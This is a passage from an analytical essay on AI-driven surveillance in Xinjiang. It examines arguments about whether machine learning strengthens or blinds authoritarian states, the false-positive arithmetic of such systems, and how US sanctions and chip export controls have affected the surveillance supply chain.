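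The systems described in leaked files from a Chinese exporter of internet controls come closer to what Andersen called "plug and play". According to Law's summary of an analysis of the files by the research group InterSecLab, these systems use AI to find patterns in network traffic and score behaviour, then flag suspicious users. Human analysts review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide what to do. The files are good evidence that systems with the IJOP's division of labour, in which software flags people and humans decide what to do, are now exported. They do not show how many people a foreign buyer has arrested using such a system, or whether the same police would have arrested them anyway.

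Iran is a useful comparison because its government faced a much larger part of its own population. After the protests of 2022, it installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the code, and that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras clearly did not replace armed force, though they may have helped the police identify people, and one country's failure does not prove that the technology is useless.

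### Whether AI makes dictators blinder

Harari expects centralized data to improve a dictatorship's decisions, but the political scientist Henry Farrell conjectured in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* (2019) that machine learning could make them worse. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and the data often reflect the prejudices of whoever collected them. If the police already distrust a group, they arrest more of its members. The arrests enter the records, and software trained on those records directs more police to the same group, so the initial bias leads to errors that reinforce it.

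This happens in democracies too, but there the victims can organise, journalists can investigate, and an opposition party gains by pointing out the failure. In a dictatorship these corrections are weak or missing, and nobody wants to tell leaders that their policies have failed. Farrell predicted that groups the state already disliked would suffer even more discrimination, "of the sort that we are seeing against the Uighur today". He also predicted that the state would make large planning mistakes without noticing them, because its own policies had corrupted its data.

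Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace developed the conjecture into a direct argument against the tyranny thesis in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They compare governments to feedback systems, which act and then have to learn whether the action worked. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built an online disease-reporting system. When Covid appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials avoided using it, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until their political meetings were over. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. Better algorithms would not have helped in either case, because the people entering the data had reasons to falsify it.

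Both are examples of bad data in general, not of machine learning going wrong. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested the machine-learning part. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes the experiment. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a real model from a Chinese social media company. Yang could then examine how well an AI censor learns from what people post under censorship.

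An AI censor learns badly from censored posts, because people who fear punishment leave out what would be most useful for training it. Training on more of these posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who discussed similar subjects without censorship, improved it significantly. Yang reports in a later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government most needs its censors.

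The Twitter result can support either side. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang 2023) concludes that autocracies have the advantage, because they can collect useful data from democracies while democracies take in data that repression has distorted. Law is less worried, because Chinese users invent puns and homophones that rarely appear on foreign platforms, so imported posts are only partly useful for catching them. The two views are compatible if foreign data improves the censor, but much less than data from a free Chinese internet would.

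Yang's results may apply less to Xinjiang because Yang tested censorship, which depends on what people choose to write. Much of the IJOP's data came from things that are harder to fake or avoid, like buying petrol, using electricity and carrying a phone past a checkpoint.

But the officials could falsify data, and some did. The official who told Human Rights Watch about asking leading questions and filling in forms to match was giving the platform falsely reassuring data. Xinjiang also had a feedback loop like the one Farrell describes, although it didn't need machine learning. Relatives of suspects became suspects themselves, as the Aksu List shows, so each detention could produce more suspects.

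None of this necessarily harmed the government. In a comment on Farrell's 2019 post, a reader who signed as Ben distinguished between two meanings of bias, getting the facts wrong and treating a group unjustly. Factual errors may well weaken a dictatorship. It is much less clear why injustice would, if the group really does contain more dissidents than other groups and the state does not mind punishing its other members.

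Anastasopoulos and Lian put a similar assumption about costs into numbers. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99% accurate, meaning it misjudges one person in a hundred, it will catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Roughly 999 in every 1,000 alerts will be false. A lower error rate would shrink the problem, but no amount of computing power will remove it as long as real threats are so rare. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system a waste of money, or pursue them and make enemies of thousands of people.

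At the same error rate, the system would wrongly flag about 130,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims. The usual estimate is that the camps held one million people. The authorities accepted far more false alarms than this supposedly unworkable system would have produced, and they built more camps to hold the people detained. Officials who had detained 67% of the people on one week's list were told to try harder. For a government with these aims, a false alarm only means housing and guarding one more person.

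The objection therefore weakens Harari's claim much more than the claim about repression. A state needs accurate information to run an economy or stop an epidemic, but it can frighten a minority into obedience with bad data, and arbitrary arrests may even frighten people more. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects, as the checkpoints in Xinjiang did with Alim.

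Farrell's 2019 post predicted that AI would blind dictatorships to their own errors and make them "both more radically monstrous and more radically unstable". Xinjiang is consistent with the prediction of greater cruelty, but it is a poor test of the predicted instability, because the Party could be wrong about so small a minority for decades without endangering its rule.

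## Xinjiang in US sanctions and export controls

Since 2018, the US government has used four kinds of measures against the officials and companies behind the surveillance in Xinjiang or, partly because of surveillance, against Chinese technology more broadly.

| Measure | What it restricts | Use connected with Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of US goods, software and technology to the organisations named, which need a licence | Developer of the IJOP app (2018); Xinjiang police and surveillance companies (2019) |
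| Global Magnitsky sanctions | Access to any US property, and nearly all dealings with Americans | Chen Quanguo and the regional police (2020) |
| Investment ban | Trading by Americans in the named company's shares | SenseTime and eight other companies (2021) |
| Chip export controls | Sales to China of chips above a set performance, and of equipment for making them | No one by name (2022) |

Of the four measures, only the chip controls apply to a whole country. They are also the hardest to justify by what happened in Xinjiang, because the police there do not seem to have needed advanced chips.

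### The official reasons

The first measure to affect an IJOP supplier was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018), a Commerce Department rule that added 44 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in August 2018. One was Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, which Human Rights Watch later identified as the developer of the IJOP app. The Bureau accused the company of illicitly buying American goods for unauthorised military use, and the rule officially had nothing to do with Xinjiang. It also covered several research institutes of CETC, the military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the platform, but not the subsidiary itself.

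Human rights became the stated reason for restrictions in 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* named the Xinjiang police, 18 local police bureaus, the regional police college and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition specialists SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The Bureau cited the listed entities' part in "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Muslim minorities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was apparently the first time it had listed companies for human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules. For nearly all goods, the Bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence to export to the listed entities. The committee that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

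On 9 July 2020 the Treasury sanctioned Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, the regional police force, and its current and former heads. Human Rights Watch had called for sanctions on Chen in its 2019 study of the app. Axios reported in *U.S. sanctions Chinese officials over Uighur human rights abuses* (2020) that the Trump administration had until then repeatedly put trade negotiations ahead of punishing China over Xinjiang.

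*Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials*, the U.S. Treasury's announcement, calls the IJOP one of the first examples of a government using AI for racial profiling. Citing press reports, it adds that the platform looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance. This is probably a mix-up, since the platform seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. The wording closely resembles a 2019 New York Times article about face-recognition cameras, and in December 2021 the Treasury used almost the same words about Yitu's face recognition. The case against Chen doesn't depend on this claim, since he ran the campaign whatever the software did. But the announcement gave official backing to the idea that an AI was picking out Uyghurs by their faces and sending them to the camps.

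On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from trading in SenseTime's shares. According to *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a SenseTime subsidiary had developed face recognition that could determine ethnicity, and its patent applications highlighted the ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. The applications are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they don't show that the Xinjiang police used it.

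Six days later the Treasury extended the ban to eight more companies, all of which were already on the Entity List. They included Megvii, Yitu and the drone maker DJI. Another was Leon Technology, which the Treasury says helped build the IJOP (*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*).

The chip controls of October 2022 had a much wider purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified them first by China's military modernisation, citing nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and radar among other examples. It then added that China was using advanced AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights" to track its citizens, but did not mention Xinjiang or the Uyghurs in that passage.

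### American technology in the system

The best-known evidence for controlling chip exports comes from a computing centre in Urumqi. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center since it opened in 2016 (article reposted by SemiWiki). Its computers searched surveillance video for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. The centre ranked 221st among the world's fastest computers in 2018 and 135th in November 2019, after it received new chips, according to another copy of the article on the blog of Low (2020). Chinese security forces ran two data centres next door. When a reporter tried to visit in 2019, plainclothes police followed him and a guard turned him away, so it is unclear how much of the centre's capacity went to police work.

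Members of Congress wrote to the heads of Intel and Nvidia that December. In the letter to Nvidia, which the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) published, they raised concerns about its sales to the companies and security agencies responsible for the abuses. Intel and Nvidia had sold the chips to Sugon, the Chinese company that built the centre. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada said it was unclear whether the two companies knew how Sugon would use them.

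Some American products in Xinjiang had little to do with computing power. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Thermo Fisher, a Massachusetts company, had supplied the region's police with DNA sequencers while the authorities were collecting DNA from much of the population. In 2019 Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling such equipment in Xinjiang.

The Associated Press made the broadest accusation in September 2025. Its investigation, which Fortune (2025) published, found that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state" over 25 years. It said they had sold billions of dollars of technology to the police, the government and surveillance companies, and had brought predictive policing to China. In its main example from Xinjiang, the Chinese company Landasoft had sold IBM's i2 software, which police use to map links between people, then copied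 it and built a policing platform for the region on the copy.

IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014. Thermo Fisher had marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, but said the kits could not tell ethnic groups apart. Nvidia said it does not work with police in China and had not designed the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, for police surveillance. The Citizen's *How American technology helps China persecute its religious minority* notes that companies have consistently argued that they obeyed US export laws. Obeying them was fairly easy before 2017 or 2018, because they restricted only a small number of Chinese buyers with open military links.

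The Associated Press overstates the role of American technology when it says the technology "allowed" the mass detentions, which the authorities could probably have carried out without the software. It has much stronger evidence that American know-how got into the system. That evidence is also a problem for supporters of export controls, because a licence requirement cannot take back software that somebody has already copied.

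### What the chip controls would have blocked

In 2020 there was a good practical case for controls. Millward and Peterson (2020) argued that China lacked viable alternatives to the chips and storage that Western companies were selling it. If they were right, cutting off the supply would have made surveillance more expensive and perhaps less effective. They also wanted Washington to state clearer aims, such as closing the camps and ending the profiling of people who had committed no crime.

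Hikvision acknowledged that the export restrictions had hurt its financial performance, according to Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance*. But The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that the company was still selling these cameras, with American hardware, almost four years after its listing. Police forces also had legal ways to buy American products. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* describes purchases through trade fairs, distributors and American companies' own subsidiaries in China.

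Hardly any of the surveillance in Xinjiang used the most advanced chips. The Bureau's 2022 rule set its threshold at about the level of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The police began filling the camps in 2017, using chips that the rule would have let them buy. The rule also restricts chips for supercomputers that perform at least 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations a second. In November 2019 only a handful of computers in the world were that fast, and the Urumqi centre, which ranked 135th, was not among them.

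Most of the IJOP's known work was lighter still, since ordinary servers have handled simple rules and list searches for decades.

Face recognition doesn't need much computing power, at least at a single site. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), written for the Washington research group C4ADS, examines government documents on data centres in Xinjiang. One case is a vocational school in Yanqi that belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies and is under US sanctions.

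In October 2024 the school ordered a "smart campus" system for about $113,000. It includes 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals for the cafeteria and building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify a person in under 0.2 seconds. The system sends staff a photo when a student breaks curfew. The processing runs on ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti graphics cards, which Nvidia makes mainly for video games.

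These parts are all below the control threshold, which Kondi considers a critical gap. But a threshold low enough to stop this system would also cover ordinary gaming computers, and the US government seems unlikely to keep those out of every school in China.

Kondi also cites a Bloomberg analysis of much larger projects, in which Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 export-controlled Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. The location alone is weak evidence that the chips are for policing Uyghurs, because companies build data centres in western China for its plentiful land and energy, and many of the customers are in the east.

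The better argument for chip controls is about future surveillance. Developers need advanced chips to train the language models that could take over officials' work. Using such models on 13 million people would also take far more computing power than running the system that controls a school's doors. Controls might therefore limit both how good the models become and how many people the police can use them on.

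But Chinese companies already make capable language models, and companies that cannot import chips may be able to rent computing power. A surveillance system also needs more than chips. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) says that hardware, digital components and know-how made the repression possible, and that many of these inputs were Western. As with Amodei's argument, Xinjiang shows only that the Chinese government would be willing to use the tools.

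Another argument for controls is that Americans should not take part in the abuses, even if a Chinese company would fill the order instead. This argument applies even if the controls don't reduce surveillance. But it depends on the buyer, and it covers a DNA sequencer or a gaming card as much as an advanced chip, so it supports the 2019 listings much better than it supports a limit on what everyone in China can buy.

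Beijing has long said that Washington uses human rights as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. The accusation has some merit for the chip controls, since Washington would probably have adopted the same rule on military grounds alone, without mentioning surveillance. It fits the earlier measures less well, because an administration looking for a pretext is unlikely to have delayed the Xinjiang sanctions to protect trade talks. Human rights seem to have mattered to Washington but to have usually come second. American motives have no bearing on whether the abuses happened.

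### What Chinese purchasing records show

The best evidence on how the measures have worked comes from *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), which C4ADS published in September. It uses procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the total at 346,298 records. About 134,000 of these come from Xinjiang, including those of the Production and Construction Corps.

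To find the surveillance contracts, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record with at least two of them. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), this produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed the police as the buyer. A local company, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had the most contracts, with 14, followed by the regional branch of China Mobile with ten.

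Kondi found that Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions, are still major manufacturers of the surveillance equipment that Chinese authorities buy. Western technology and partnerships helped build China's surveillance industry, which now includes the world's largest manufacturers. As the industry grows, measures aimed only at named manufacturers achieve less. Foreign companies are still part of its supply chain.

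The listings did not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to the Chinese state. The Entity List restricts what Hikvision can buy from America, not what it can sell in China, so it could have stopped those sales only indirectly, by cutting off American parts. Hikvision's continued sales suggest that it has replaced those parts or found ways to keep getting them.

We can't tell from the records how much harder the listings made this. The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, almost a year after Hikvision's listing, so we can't use them to compare the periods before and after it. Hikvision may be paying more for worse components, which a government tender would not show. C4ADS also warns that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts.

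Kondi proposes targeting distributors and end users as well as manufacturers. The authorities buy surveillance systems largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecoms companies. One of these is China Telecom, whose Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and works for the Production and Construction Corps. China Telecom is under the investment ban but not on the Entity List, so Americans may not trade its shares but can still sell it equipment that needs no licence. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi recommends adding the company and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, and requiring the government to check where sensitive exports end up.

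The 2019 rule already requires a licence whenever the Xinjiang police are the final user, even if they buy the goods from a reseller inside China. These resales are hard to detect. Watching a few large distributors would be easier than tracking millions of graphics cards, but listing a distributor would have little effect on contracts that use only Chinese equipment.

### The dispute over Nvidia

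In 2025 the American debate about chips for China centred on Nvidia. The government blocked sales of the H20 in April and reversed the decision in July. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Opponents warned mainly that the chips would help China's military and that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Nvidia and its supporters replied that a ban would drive Chinese customers to Huawei.

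Surveillance was a minor theme, although the Associated Press questioned Nvidia about the H20. C4ADS raised surveillance again in 2026, but its main proposals concern China Telecom, distributors and checks on where exports go. All the American hardware that Kondi found in the Xinjiang data-centre documents was below the export-control threshold, so a ban on the H20 or H200 would not have affected it.
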